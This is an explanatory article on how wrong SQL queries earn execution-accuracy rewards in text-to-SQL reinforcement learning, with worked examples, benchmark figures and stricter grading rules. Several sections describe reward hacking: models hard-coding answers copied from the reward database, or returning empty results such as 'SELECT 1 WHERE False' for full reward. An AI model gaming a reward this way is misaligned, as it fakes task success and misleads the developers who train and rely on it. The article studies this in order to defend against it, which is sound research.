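# False positives of execution-accuracy rewards in text-to-SQL reinforcement learning

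## What text-to-SQL is and how a query earns its reward

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language for requesting data from relational databases. A relational database keeps its data in tables, and its schema lists the tables, their columns and the links between them. A text-to-SQL system, now almost always a large language model, receives the question and the schema, often with notes on what the columns mean, and writes a query. Researchers usually score the system by running its query on one database and comparing the result with that of a reference query. Since 2025, many have also used this comparison as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that scored well. But a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence. It then counts as correct on the benchmark, and in training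 the model learns to write more queries like it.

### One question and two tables

Suppose a small bookshop keeps one table of orders and one table of the items in each order.

| orders.order_id | orders.customer | orders.coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Ruiz | SPRING |
| 2 | Ana Ruiz | NULL |
| 3 | Ben Okafor | NULL |

| items.order_id | items.title | items.price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Atlas | 20 |
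| 2 | Poems | 10 |
| 3 | Poems | 10 |
| 3 | Cookbook | 30 |

Someone asks: "How much does Ana Ruiz spend on an average order?" The reference query that a benchmark or training set supplies for a question is the gold query. For this question it could be:

```sql
SELECT AVG(total)
FROM (SELECT SUM(items.price) AS total
      FROM orders
      JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.order_id
      WHERE orders.customer = 'Ana Ruiz'
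      GROUP BY orders.order_id)
```

The inner query matches each item to its order, keeps Ana's orders and adds up the prices in each, which gives 20 and 10. The outer query averages the two totals and returns 15. The example is a simplified version of one in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines about training a model for text-to-SQL.

Readers need only a few SQL constructs to follow most of the errors that matter for rewards. The right-hand column applies each one to the bookshop.

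| Construct | Effect | In the bookshop |
|---|---|---|
| `WHERE` | Filters: keeps the rows that meet a condition | `price > 15` keeps the atlas and the cookbook |
| `JOIN … ON` | Pairs rows of two tables whose named columns agree. A row without a partner drops out, unless the query uses `LEFT JOIN` | Joining on `order_id` gives four rows, one per item, each with a customer's name |
| `DISTINCT` | Removes repeated rows from the result | `SELECT customer` lists Ana twice, `SELECT DISTINCT customer` once |
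| `COUNT`, `SUM`, `AVG`, `MIN`, `MAX` | Aggregates: reduce many rows to one value, or to one value per group with `GROUP BY` | `SUM(price)` is 70. Per order it is 20, 10 and 40 |
| `NULL` | Marks a missing value. A comparison with it is neither true nor false, so a filter drops the row, and aggregates over a column skip it | `COUNT(*)` on orders is 3 and `COUNT(coupon)` is 1. The filter `coupon <> 'SPRING'` keeps no row at all |
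| `ORDER BY` | Sorts the result. Without it, row order means nothing | `ORDER BY price DESC` puts the cookbook first |
| `LIMIT` | Keeps only the first few rows | `ORDER BY price LIMIT 1` returns one of the two poetry rows, and SQL leaves open which |

### Benchmarks and execution accuracy

Most papers report results on two benchmarks, Spider and BIRD. Spider, the older one, was released in 2018 and has 10,181 questions over 200 databases in 138 domains, according to *SQL-R1* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025). BIRD has 12,751 questions over 95 databases and is meant to be closer to working conditions. Its questions come with short pieces of external knowledge, for example that "sodium-free" means a sodium value of exactly 0. Spider 2.0 is newer and much harder, with one part that runs on SQLite, a small database engine, and another on the Snowflake data platform. In *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao,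 Sun and colleagues, 2025), a seven-billion-parameter model reached 67.7% on BIRD's development set and 11.9% on the SQLite part of Spider 2.0.

The percentages are execution accuracy (EX), the share of questions on which the model's query returns the same result as the gold query on the benchmark's one database. Write $q_i$ for the model's query on question $i$, $g_i$ for the gold query, $D_i$ for the database and $[\![q]\!]_D$ for the result of running $q$ on $D$. Then, over $N$ questions,

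$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,[\![q_i]\!]_{D_i} = [\![g_i]\!]_{D_i}\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 if not. The equals sign conceals a decision, the comparison rule, about whether repeated rows and the order of rows count.

Thinking Machines report that the best score on BIRD's leaderboard rose from just below 70% in 2024 to 82% in 2026, compared with 92.96% for humans. Neighbouring entries often have similar scores. In May 2025, the top three entries in the single-model category scored 71.8%, 70.6% and 70.0% on the test set, so a few wrongly accepted queries in every hundred could reorder them.

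### From a score to a reward

The older way to train a text-to-SQL model is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce gold queries token by token. This penalises a correct query whenever its wording differs from the gold one, and SQL nearly always offers several ways to write the same thing. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not require matching wording. Instead, a program applies a fixed rule to check whether an attempt succeeded. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) attributes the appeal of RLVR to its simplicity, since the reward comes directly from running the SQL, without training a separate model to judge answers.

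One training step, as Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Think2SQL*, lay it out, begins with a prompt that contains the question, the external knowledge and the schema. The model samples a group of complete attempts at it, or rollouts, each with some written reasoning and a final query. A program runs every final query and assigns each rollout a reward. In the plainest version the rollout with final query $q$ receives

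$$r = \mathbb{1}\big[\,[\![q]\!]_D = [\![g]\!]_D\big],$$

that is, 1 if the query matches the gold result on the one database and 0 otherwise. This is the single-database reward. It is also exactly the term inside the sum for EX, so a query that would slip past the benchmark slips past the training check too.

Most of these systems turn rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each rollout against the others on the same question. With $G$ rollouts and rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

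$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token of the rollout gets the same advantage, so the reasoning, a correct filter and a faulty join all move together. The update itself maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

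The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of the rollout under the updated model $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to change the model too much on one batch, and the last term penalises drift from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Yao and colleagues used 16 rollouts per question with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.001$.

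When rewards are 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on the share $p$ of the group that the check accepts. The rewards have mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so an accepted rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a rejected one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In a group of 16, these advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58 if four rollouts are accepted, and 3.87 and −0.26 if one is accepted. If none or all are accepted, the rewards are equal and the group provides no preference between rollouts.

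If the only accepted query in the group is right by luck, it gets an advantage of 3.87, the largest that a group of this size can produce. If four correct queries share a group with four lucky ones, all eight get 1.0, whereas the four correct ones alone would have received 1.73 each. Training then reinforces the lucky queries and pushes less strongly toward the correct ones.

### What three well-known systems reward

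Yao and colleagues describe the reward of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, a family of models from the data company Snowflake, as "based solely on execution correctness", though it also gives slight credit to queries that merely run. A query earns 1 if its result matches the gold result, 0.1 if it runs but the result doesn't match, and 0 otherwise. The later paper *Reward Blindness* (2026) leaves out the middle value and writes the reward as a pure match. Yao and colleagues kept the reward simple because, they argue, rewards with many components invite reward hacking, in which the model collects points without doing the task. When they tried finer-grained designs, the models became "lazy" and settled for short-term gains. Their largest model reached 71.83% on BIRD's test set and the top of the single-model leaderboard, which suggests that a simple execution check provides a good deal of useful training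 signal.

SQL-R1, by Ma and colleagues, uses a more elaborate reward that also centres on EX. It adds four terms: 1 or −1 for the format of the answer, 2 or −2 for whether the query runs, 3 or −3 for whether its result is correct by EX, and a length bonus given only when the result is correct. A well-formed query that runs and matches therefore gets 6 plus the bonus, which is at most about 1.5, while one that runs but does not match gets 0.

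SkyRL-SQL, from Berkeley and Anyscale, lets the model send trial queries to the database and see the results before answering. Liu, Hegde and colleagues (2025) trained the model on about 600 examples and concluded in *SkyRL-SQL* that "simple rewards suffice". The newsletter Machine Learning at Scale's *text to sql just got a lot better* describes two binary rewards, one for keeping to the format and one for a final query whose result exactly matches the gold result. The model card of *Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-SkyRL-SQL*, a model trained with the same recipe, likewise describes a reward that depends only on the outcome. *VerlTool* (2025), which reuses the SkyRL-SQL training questions, gives 1 for a match and −1 otherwise.

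Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged. Among rollouts that are well formed and run without error, rewards of 1 and 0.1, 6 and 0 (ignoring the length bonus), and 1 and −1 therefore all produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. So for the question of lucky matches, all three systems are equivalent to using the single-database reward.

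Some reward designs supplement or replace the execution check. *Reward Blindness* describes Reasoning-SQL, which combines the check with credit for naming the right tables and columns, for overlap with the gold query's text and for a language-model judge's score, and Graph-Reward-SQL, which compares the structure of the generated and gold queries without running them. Papicchio and colleagues give partial credit for the share of correct cells in the result and find that this helps small models, which rarely write a perfect query early in training. Partial credit doesn't catch wrong queries that happen to return the right result, because it is based on the same result table, and in their scheme a query that passes the execution check automatically gets full marks on the partial measures.

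### What a match leaves open

Here is a shorter answer to the question about Ana Ruiz:

```sql
SELECT AVG(items.price)
FROM orders
JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.order_id
WHERE orders.customer = 'Ana Ruiz'
```

The shorter query averages the prices of single items without first adding them up by order. On the bookshop's data it returns 15, the same as the gold query, because each of Ana's orders contains only one item. If a second item priced at 6 were added to her order number 2, the gold query would return 18 and the shorter one 12. The altered bookshop is a counterexample database, one on which the two queries return different results.

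What one would like to know is whether no such database exists. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, state this as semantic equivalence. Two queries $q_1$ and $q_2$ are equivalent if

$$\forall D \in \mathcal{D}:\ [\![q_1]\!]_D = [\![q_2]\!]_D,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ contains every possible database with the given schema. Equivalence is undecidable in general: no program can take any two SQL queries and always come back with the right verdict. The root of this is a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, from which it follows that no program can determine, for every query, whether it returns an empty result on all finite databases. The difficulty is lopsided. A patient search through ever larger databases will at some point find a counterexample if there is one, but if there is none the search never ends, and no number of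 matches along the way proves equivalence. Formal tools do prove it for restricted kinds of query. The ones available to Zhong and colleagues could not handle sorting or comparisons of decimal numbers, both of which are common in text-to-SQL.

Practical checks therefore sit on one side or the other of equivalence, and Zhong and colleagues arrange them in a chain:

exact match ⇒ semantic equivalence ⇒ match on a test suite ⇒ match on a single database.

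Exact match means the two queries have the same text. A test suite is a set of databases, and a query passes if it agrees with the gold query on all of them. The last arrow holds only if the suite includes the single database. In general, none of the arrows can be reversed. For example, the shorter bookshop query matches on a single database but would fail on any suite that included the altered one.

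It follows from this chain that exact-match accuracy is a lower bound on the share of queries equivalent to the gold query, and EX is an upper bound, provided the comparison rule never rejects an equivalent query. Test-suite accuracy (TS), the share of questions on which the query matches on every database of the suite, is a closer upper bound under the same condition.

A false positive is a query that passes a check because its result matches that of a correct query, even though the two are not equivalent. A false negative is a query that the check rejects even though it is equivalent to a correct one. Strict text comparison produces false negatives, which were the better-known problem for years. When Zhong and colleagues examined 21 systems from the Spider leaderboard, Spider's official measure compared queries clause by clause. They found that it had a false negative rate of 2.5% on average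 and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. Running the queries and comparing their results avoids most false negatives but introduces false positives.

Both definitions refer to a correct query rather than the gold query because the gold query can be wrong. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had experts review 2,500 questions from BIRD's training set, and the experts corrected the gold query in 52% of them. When the gold query is wrong, even a perfect test of equivalence to it would reward incorrect queries, and a correct query could receive 0.

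Researchers who trained models to write programs from answers alone had the same problem years earlier, and called programs that reached the right answer by coincidence "spurious." In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) used questions about Wikipedia tables that had answers but no reference programs. For a question about where an athlete's last first-place finish occurred, one candidate program picked the race with the longest time, which happened to be the right row. Pasupat and Liang altered the tables and paid crowdworkers to answer the questions again on the altered versions, which removed 92.1% of the spurious candidates. Text-to-SQL does not need crowdworkers for this step, because running the gold query on an altered database gives the new answer, though that answer is only as reliable as the gold query.

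## How a wrong query returns the right result

A wrong query earns the single-database reward when the database has no rows that would make the query return the wrong result. For example, suppose a retailer has seven orders, all in one table called `sales`.

| order_id | customer | city | year | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amira | Leeds | 2025 | completed |
| 2 | Brian | Leeds | 2025 | completed |
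| 3 | Chloe | Leeds | 2025 | completed |
| 4 | Dev | York | 2025 | completed |
| 5 | Dev | York | 2025 | completed |
| 6 | Ella | York | 2025 | cancelled |
| 7 | Farid | York | 2024 | completed |

Someone asks how many customers in Leeds made a completed purchase in 2025. Amira, Brian and Chloe qualify, with one order each, so the gold query returns 3:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM sales
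WHERE city = 'Leeds' AND year = 2025 AND status = 'completed'
```

Four wrong queries return 3 as well:

```sql
-- counts orders, not customers
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM sales
WHERE city = 'Leeds' AND year = 2025 AND status = 'completed'

-- has no status filter
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM sales
WHERE city = 'Leeds' AND year = 2025

-- has no year filter
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM sales
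WHERE city = 'Leeds' AND status = 'completed'

-- is a constant
SELECT 3
```

All five queries get a reward of 1. Each line of the next table shows their results after adding one row to the original seven.

| Row added | Gold | Counts orders | No status filter | No year filter | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Amira, Leeds, 2025, completed | 3 | **4** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
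| Grace, Leeds, 2025, cancelled | 3 | 3 | **4** | 3 | 3 |
| Hugo, Leeds, 2024, completed | 3 | 3 | 3 | **4** | 3 |
| Ines, Leeds, 2025, completed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **3** |

Each added row exposes only one of the wrong queries, and the row has to fit that query's error. If Amira, rather than Grace, had placed the cancelled order, the query without a status filter would still have returned 3, because `DISTINCT` counts Amira once no matter how many orders she has.

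The original table already contains a repeat buyer, a cancelled order and an order from 2024, but all of them are in York. If the question had been about York, the correct answer would have been 1, the first three wrong queries would each have returned 2, and the constant would have been wrong too.

Language models make the same mistakes on larger databases. In *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) asked a small model how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025, but its query counted orders instead. Every buyer in the database had placed one order, so both counts were 10. On an altered copy, where two customers had placed five orders between them, the correct answer was 12 and the model's query returned 15.

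*SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He et al., 2025) searched for counterexample databases to find model queries on BIRD that were wrong but returned the right result. One question asks for the college of a member called Katy who has a particular major. A model's query left out the major but still returned the same result as the reference query, as it would on any database where every Katy has that major. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes the same problem with a missing salary condition, which makes no difference if all the relevant employees in the test data earn enough to meet it.

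### Results with nothing in them

The retailer has no customers in Hull. Someone asks which customers there made a completed purchase:

```sql
SELECT customer FROM sales WHERE city = 'Hull' AND status = 'completed'
SELECT customer FROM sales WHERE city = 'Hull' AND status = 'cancelled'
```

When the correct query returns an empty table, so does any wrong query whose filter matches no rows, for example because of a misspelt city or an impossible date. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model can earn full reward on such questions with `SELECT 1 WHERE False`, which never returns any rows and has nothing to do with the question. Dataset builders can remove questions with empty answers before training.

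Sometimes the answer is empty because the gold query is faulty. Zhong and colleagues found a gold query in Spider that selects cities with a population `BETWEEN 160000 AND 90000`. `BETWEEN` takes the lower bound first, so no city in any database can match. Changing the upper bound to 21,687 produces a semantically equivalent query, which no test against the gold query, however strict, would reject.

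Aggregates over no rows are harder to notice. The bookshop from the previous section has never sold a dictionary:

```sql
SELECT SUM(price) FROM items WHERE title = 'Dictionary'
SELECT MAX(price) FROM items WHERE title = 'Dictionary'
```

A wrong query and the gold query can both return `NULL` because they aggregate over no rows. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, a sum over no rows is null, not zero, and so are the other standard aggregates except `COUNT`. Any query that takes a sum, an average or a maximum over a filter that no row satisfies will therefore match a gold result of `NULL`. The result table has a row containing `NULL`, so a check for empty tables alone would miss the problem. `COUNT` returns 0 over no rows, so a wrong query can just as easily match a gold answer of 0 by accident.

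### Counts, joins and averages

When a filter leaves exactly one row, `SUM`, `AVG`, `MIN` and `MAX` all return the value in that row. The bookshop has sold one atlas, for 20, so a query for the total spent on atlases returns the same result as one for the average price. *Data Generation for Testing and Grading SQL Queries* (Chandra, Chawda and colleagues, 2014) describes XData, a system that builds small databases for marking students' SQL homework. To catch a wrong aggregate, XData generates three rows, two with the same non-zero value and one with a different value. With prices of 10, 10 and 30, the sum is 50, the average 16.7, the minimum 10, the maximum 30 and the count 3. Adding `DISTINCT` changes the sum to 40, the average to 20 and the count to 2.

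`COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(coupon)` return the same result if every order has a coupon. XData distinguishes them by setting the column to NULL in a whole group of rows, which makes the second count 0. But if the schema forbids NULLs in that column, the two queries are equivalent. Whether such a query is wrong therefore depends on the schema's constraints.

Databases can also mark missing values with a zero. One BIRD question asks for the range of basketball players' body mass index. The original gold query took the minimum and maximum over all players, including those with no recorded weight or height. Zhu and colleagues added the condition that weight and height both be above 0. The two versions would return the same range on a table with complete records.

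Joins can multiply rows, an effect that database engineers call fan-out. Suppose a company keeps invoices in one table and payments in another, and someone asks for the total amount invoiced:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM invoices

SELECT SUM(invoices.amount)
FROM invoices
JOIN payments ON payments.invoice_id = invoices.invoice_id
```

The join produces one row per payment, so the sums agree as long as each invoice has exactly one payment. The second query counts an invoice paid in two instalments twice and leaves out an unpaid invoice. If one invoice for 50 is unpaid and another for 50 is paid in two instalments, the errors cancel out and the total is still right. Adding a row that the query handles wrongly therefore doesn't guarantee a different result.

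*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) compares nine queries that deliberately contain such errors with correct ones, on a database with extra rows that trigger fan-out. Eight of the faulty queries returned a different result from the correct query, and one returned the same result. The databases are missing from the published archive, so outsiders cannot rerun the test.

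The choice between `JOIN` and `LEFT JOIN` matters only when some row in the left table has no match in the right one. In a teaching example from Chandra and colleagues, the task is to list all courses, each with its department if the department's budget exceeds 70,000. The correct query filters the departments and then left-joins the courses to them. Students often join first and filter afterwards, which drops every course whose department has a smaller budget. If every department in the test data has a budget above 70,000, the students' query returns the right result and is marked correct. The two queries look so alike that a human marker can easily miss the difference too.

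A query can also average over the wrong units, as in the question about Ana Ruiz. The original example, from Thinking Machines, is about a customer named Lucas Wyldbore who orders books. Suppose a customer spent a total of $S$ on $n$ items in $m$ orders. The gold query returns the average per order, $S/m$, and the wrong query returns the average price per item, $S/n$. Every order has at least one item, so unless $S$ is zero, the two results are equal only if each order has exactly one item, as in Wyldbore's case.

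### Sorting, ties and boundaries

A question about the first or last of something usually leads to a query that sorts the rows and keeps one:

```sql
SELECT country FROM visits ORDER BY time ASC LIMIT 1
SELECT country FROM visits ORDER BY time DESC LIMIT 1
```

The first query finds the earliest visit, and the second finds the latest. If both visits took place in the same country, the queries return the same result. Klopfenstein and colleagues found a longer version of this pair in a BIRD question about which country's petrol station had the first paying customer on a certain day. For queries that return a list, a comparison rule that ignores row order can't detect a missing or reversed `ORDER BY`. Even a rule that checks row order can accept a query without `ORDER BY` if the database engine happens to return the rows in the right order.

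`LIMIT 1` also hides mistakes in the filter, because only the top row reaches the result. Another BIRD question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The gold query is meant to exclude two codes for normal results, `-` and `+-`, but because of a slip in its syntax, it excludes only `-`. A model's query excluded both codes and returned the same date, as will happen whenever the youngest patient who passes the looser filter also passes the stricter one.

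Ties cause a different problem. Asked for the most expensive title in the bookshop, a model might write either of these:

```sql
SELECT title FROM items ORDER BY price DESC LIMIT 1
SELECT title FROM items WHERE price = (SELECT MAX(price) FROM items)
```

The cookbook costs more than anything else, so both queries return it. If another book had the same price, the first query would return one of the two titles and the second would return both. Whether one title is an acceptable answer depends on the question. Two queries that both use `LIMIT 1` can also return different tied rows even though neither query is worse, and a strict check may then reject a query that a person would accept.

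Boundary errors come from confusing "over 34" with "34 or over":

```sql
SELECT name FROM people WHERE age > 34
SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34
```

The conditions `age < 34` and `age <= 34` return different results only if somebody is exactly 34. Chandra and colleagues generate one value below the boundary, one on it and one above it, which is enough to distinguish all six comparison operators. With people aged 33, 34 and 35, for example, `<` keeps the first, `<=` the first two, and `<>` the first and last, and the other three operators each keep a different selection. A query without the condition keeps all three people.

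Random data rarely include boundary values. Zhong and colleagues could not distinguish `age < (SELECT AVG(age) FROM dogs)` from the same condition with `<=`, because none of their random databases had a dog of exactly average age. Date errors can go undetected for the same reason. In tests by Rai and colleagues, 92.1% of queries with date errors still earned the reward before the researchers added a copy of the database with many order dates moved to 1 January, 31 December or just outside the year. The share then fell to 32.9%.

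In several of the BIRD examples, the mistake is in the gold query. One gold query sorts the petrol station's customers from latest to earliest, although the question asks for the first. Another includes transactions on 1 January 2012, although the question asks for those after that date. A third, for a question about platelet counts between 100 and 400, includes both limits, although the accompanying notes exclude them. In all three cases, the model's query was right, but it earned its reward only because the incorrect gold query returned the same result on the original database. On a counterexample database, it would have received 0.

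### Small slices and large databases

A question about Leeds depends only on the Leeds rows, so the size of this slice matters more than that of the whole database. As a rough model, suppose the slice contains $n$ customers, each with an independent chance $p$ of contributing a row that exposes a given error. The wrong query then passes with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If $p = 0.05$ and a slice contains a tenth of all customers, a database of 50 customers has 5 in the slice, and the error goes undetected 77% of the time. With 500 customers, the rate drops to 8%, and with 5,000 it is practically zero.

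Rai and colleagues measured how often buggy queries pass a single-database check, using synthetic retail databases with eight tables. They introduced 13 types of realistic bug into correct queries, such as a missing filter or a join that multiplies rows. With 50 customers in the database, 29.2% of the buggy queries passed. The share fell to 0.8% with 500 customers and 0.24% with 5,000.

The first tenfold increase reduced the share by a factor of about 36 and the second only by a factor of about 3. No single value of $p$ would produce this pattern. It looks more like a mixture, in which common rows expose most of the bugs and a few bugs depend on very rare ones. The pass rates for individual bugs in the small databases fit this explanation:

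| Error | Row that can expose it | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out invoice adjustments | An adjusted invoice | 69.3% |
| Leaves out refunds | A refunded order | 54.5% |
| Has no status filter | A cancelled order | 39.7% |
| Multiplies rows in a join | A payment in instalments | 30.3% |
| Counts orders instead of customers | A repeat buyer | 24.6% |
| Averages over items instead of orders | An order with several items | 2.6% |

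Orders with several items are presumably much more common in a shop's data than adjusted invoices. The book-order error is therefore the easiest of these to catch on ordinary retail data, even though it looks hard to catch in the example. A query with this error returns the right result only when the question is about a single customer like Wyldbore.

Adding rows to a real database might expose fewer wrong queries than adding rows to a synthetic one. A generator keeps adding refunds and repeat buyers, but if a company deletes its cancelled orders, its database could have ten million rows and still not expose a missing status filter. Real questions also tend to name a city, a year or a product category, and each added condition leaves fewer rows that could reveal an error.

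Narrow questions often have small numbers as answers, so a wrong query can easily return the right number by coincidence. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, looked for pairs of different Spider questions about the same database whose gold queries return identical results. They found 688 such pairs among the 1,034 development questions, and in each a model could answer the wrong question and still pass. When they ran the same pairs on a test suite of databases, only 3 pairs returned identical results on every database. They also made single changes to gold queries, such as dropping a condition or swapping an aggregate, and kept the 832 altered queries that gave a different result on at least one database in the suite. On Spider's own databases, 7.0% of these altered queries still matched the gold result.

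### Answers copied from the database

A query that mistakenly counts orders instead of customers still computes its result from the tables, whereas `SELECT 3` returns a constant without reading them. Apart from a lucky guess, a model can write `SELECT 3` only after finding out that the answer is 3, and many training set-ups make this possible. In SkyRL-SQL and in the experiments of Rai and colleagues, the model can send trial queries to the same database that later determines its reward, so it can work out the answer there and then submit the number.

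Hard-coding can be less obvious than a bare constant. The model might look up which orders qualify and list them by their IDs:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM sales WHERE order_id IN (1, 2, 3)
```

The query reads the table and returns 3, but it doesn't refer to Leeds, 2025 or completed purchases. If Ines places an order, the correct answer becomes 4, but this query still returns 3.

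A larger database catches more ordinary bugs but does not catch hard-coded answers. A buggy query passes when the database lacks a row that would expose the error, and each added customer might supply that row. A hard-coded answer is copied from the same database used to compute the reward, so it matches regardless of the database's size. Rai and colleagues tested this with a database of 150 customers, three times the original size. The share of ordinary buggy queries that passed fell to 7.8%, but every constant and every query with hard-coded IDs still earned the reward. Exposing a constant requires a database that the model has not seen and that has a different correct answer.

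The two are not always easy to distinguish. A model that explores `sales` could find that every order from Leeds is completed and leave out the status filter as unnecessary. The resulting query computes its answer, but it relies on a fact about one copy of the data. Zhu and colleagues use a checklist to guard against a related fault in gold queries. Reviewers check whether the way a query extracts text values would work on the whole database or only on the sampled rows.

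There is little evidence so far that models hard-code answers in practice. Rai and colleagues read 48 of their models' wrong attempts, 18 of which had returned the right result on the original database by luck, and found no hard-coded answers. The most common errors in the lucky attempts were adding an unnecessary status filter (five cases) and using the order date instead of the payment date (four). But these were all versions of one small model with 3.35 billion parameters, trained for at most 60 steps of reinforcement learning and explicitly instructed not to hard-code values.

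## Choosing the comparison rule and screening the questions

Some wrong queries earn the reward because the grading code ignores differences between their results and the gold result. Others earn it because the question has an answer that almost any query can return, such as an empty table. A developer can fix both problems on the original database, the first by changing the comparison rule and the second by screening the training questions.

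### Sets, multisets and ordered lists

Someone asks the bookshop for a list of every item sold, with its price, cheapest first. The gold query returns four rows:

| title | price |
|---|---|
| Poems | 10 |
| Poems | 10 |
| Atlas | 20 |
| Cookbook | 30 |

Let $c_R(t)$ be the number of times row $t$ occurs in result $R$. Two results $R$ and $S$ match as sets if they contain the same distinct rows, meaning that $c_R(t) > 0$ exactly when $c_S(t) > 0$. They match as multisets if $c_R(t) = c_S(t)$ for every row $t$. They match as ordered lists if they have the same length and the same row in every position. Ordered-list matching is the strictest of the three, and set matching is the loosest.

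| Model's result | Set | Multiset | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, Poems, Atlas, Cookbook | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Poems, Atlas, Cookbook (a needless `DISTINCT`) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Poems, Poems, Atlas, Atlas, Cookbook (a join repeats a row) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Cookbook, Atlas, Poems, Poems (sorted the wrong way) | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Poems, Poems, Cookbook (a filter drops the atlas) | rejects | rejects | rejects |

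Ordered-list matching is the right rule for this question because the question mentions an order. If it didn't, a correct query could return the rows in any order, and ordered-list matching would reject most of those orders. Multiset matching can also reject good answers. For the question "Which titles has the shop sold?", `SELECT title` returns the poetry book twice and `SELECT DISTINCT title` returns it once. Few readers would call either answer wrong, but the two don't match as multisets.

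BIRD compares results as sets, and many training rewards reuse this rule. Yao and colleagues say they match results by "the strictest available criteria" and cite BIRD's guidelines as an example.

Rai and colleagues graded 1,814 buggy queries on the original database, once with set matching and once with a stricter rule that compares multisets, or ordered lists where the gold query sorts its result. Set matching gave full reward to 37.5% of the buggy queries and the stricter rule to 29.5%. The two rules rewarded the same share of queries for each of 12 types of bug and differed only on the thirteenth, which consisted of 203 queries made by removing a `DISTINCT` that the question needed from a correct query. Set matching rewarded all 203, while the stricter rule rewarded the 28.6% for which the database happened to produce no repeated rows.

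More data would not help set matching here. A listing with `SELECT DISTINCT` and the same listing without it return the same set of rows on every possible database. (Inside `COUNT(DISTINCT …)` the keyword changes the number itself, so any rule can detect its absence if the data contain a repeat.)

Rai and colleagues also tested SkyRL-SQL's set-matching reward. They first kept its rule but also graded each query on hidden copies, which are altered versions of the database that the model never sees. The share of buggy queries that earned the reward fell by 10.3 points, from 37.5% to 27.2%. Switching to the strict rule as well lowered it by another 10.4 points. The strict rule catches more buggy queries with the copies than without them because some copies contain repeated rows that the original database lacks. With both changes, only 7.4% of the queries with a missing `DISTINCT` still passed.

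The strict rule rejected none of 2,847 correct queries, but Rai and colleagues had kept only questions for which differently worded correct queries agreed with the gold query. The rule would probably reject some correct answers to questions people wrote without such a check, like the one about titles. Both rules rewarded the same share of hard-coded answers and similar hacks, 54.1%.

### Columns, decimals and missing values

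Column order usually doesn't affect whether a result is correct. If the gold query returns title and price, a query that returns price and title should be rewarded, but a comparison by position rejects it. Rai and colleagues therefore let the grader rearrange the columns. The rearrangement has to be the same for every row. If the correct result lists two flights, Leeds to York and Hull to Leeds, a grader that sorted the values within each row would also accept a result with only one of the flights reversed.

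A comparison rule that allows columns to be reordered, provided the order is the same in every row, still accepts some wrong queries. If a question asks for revenue in 2024 and in 2025, and the correct answer is 500 and 700, a query that swaps the years returns 700 and 500 and still matches. The risk is greatest for results with a single row and several numbers of the same kind.

It is safer to reject extra columns, even though someone who asks for the most expensive title probably won't mind seeing its price too. A reward that ignored extra columns would give the model a reason to return as many as possible, and `SELECT *` would then be marked correct for many questions. It is also safer to tell the model about this rule. The prompt in *DualSQL* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026), for example, instructs the model to select only the columns the question asks for.

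Decimal numbers rarely match digit for digit, because adding the same values in a different order can give a slightly different total. Rai and colleagues round to four decimal places before comparing. This works for prices but not for very small numbers, because 0.00002 and 0.00004 both become 0 although one is twice the other. Two nearly identical values can also round to different numbers. A tolerance relative to the size of the number avoids both problems but makes the comparison more complicated.

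Different tools compare missing values differently. In SQL, `NULL = NULL` is not true, so a grader that compares tables with an ordinary SQL equality test will treat two identical rows as different if they contain a NULL. In Python, `None` equals itself, but `NaN`, which the data library pandas often substitutes for a missing number, doesn't. The grading code should explicitly treat two missing values as a match.

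Whether NULL should match 0 is a separate decision. A query might return 0 instead of NULL as the total for the bookshop's unsold dictionaries. Most people would consider 0 the better answer, but a strict grader would reject it. Accepting 0 for NULL everywhere would still be a mistake, because a NULL price can mean that the price was not recorded.

### How DualSQL compares results

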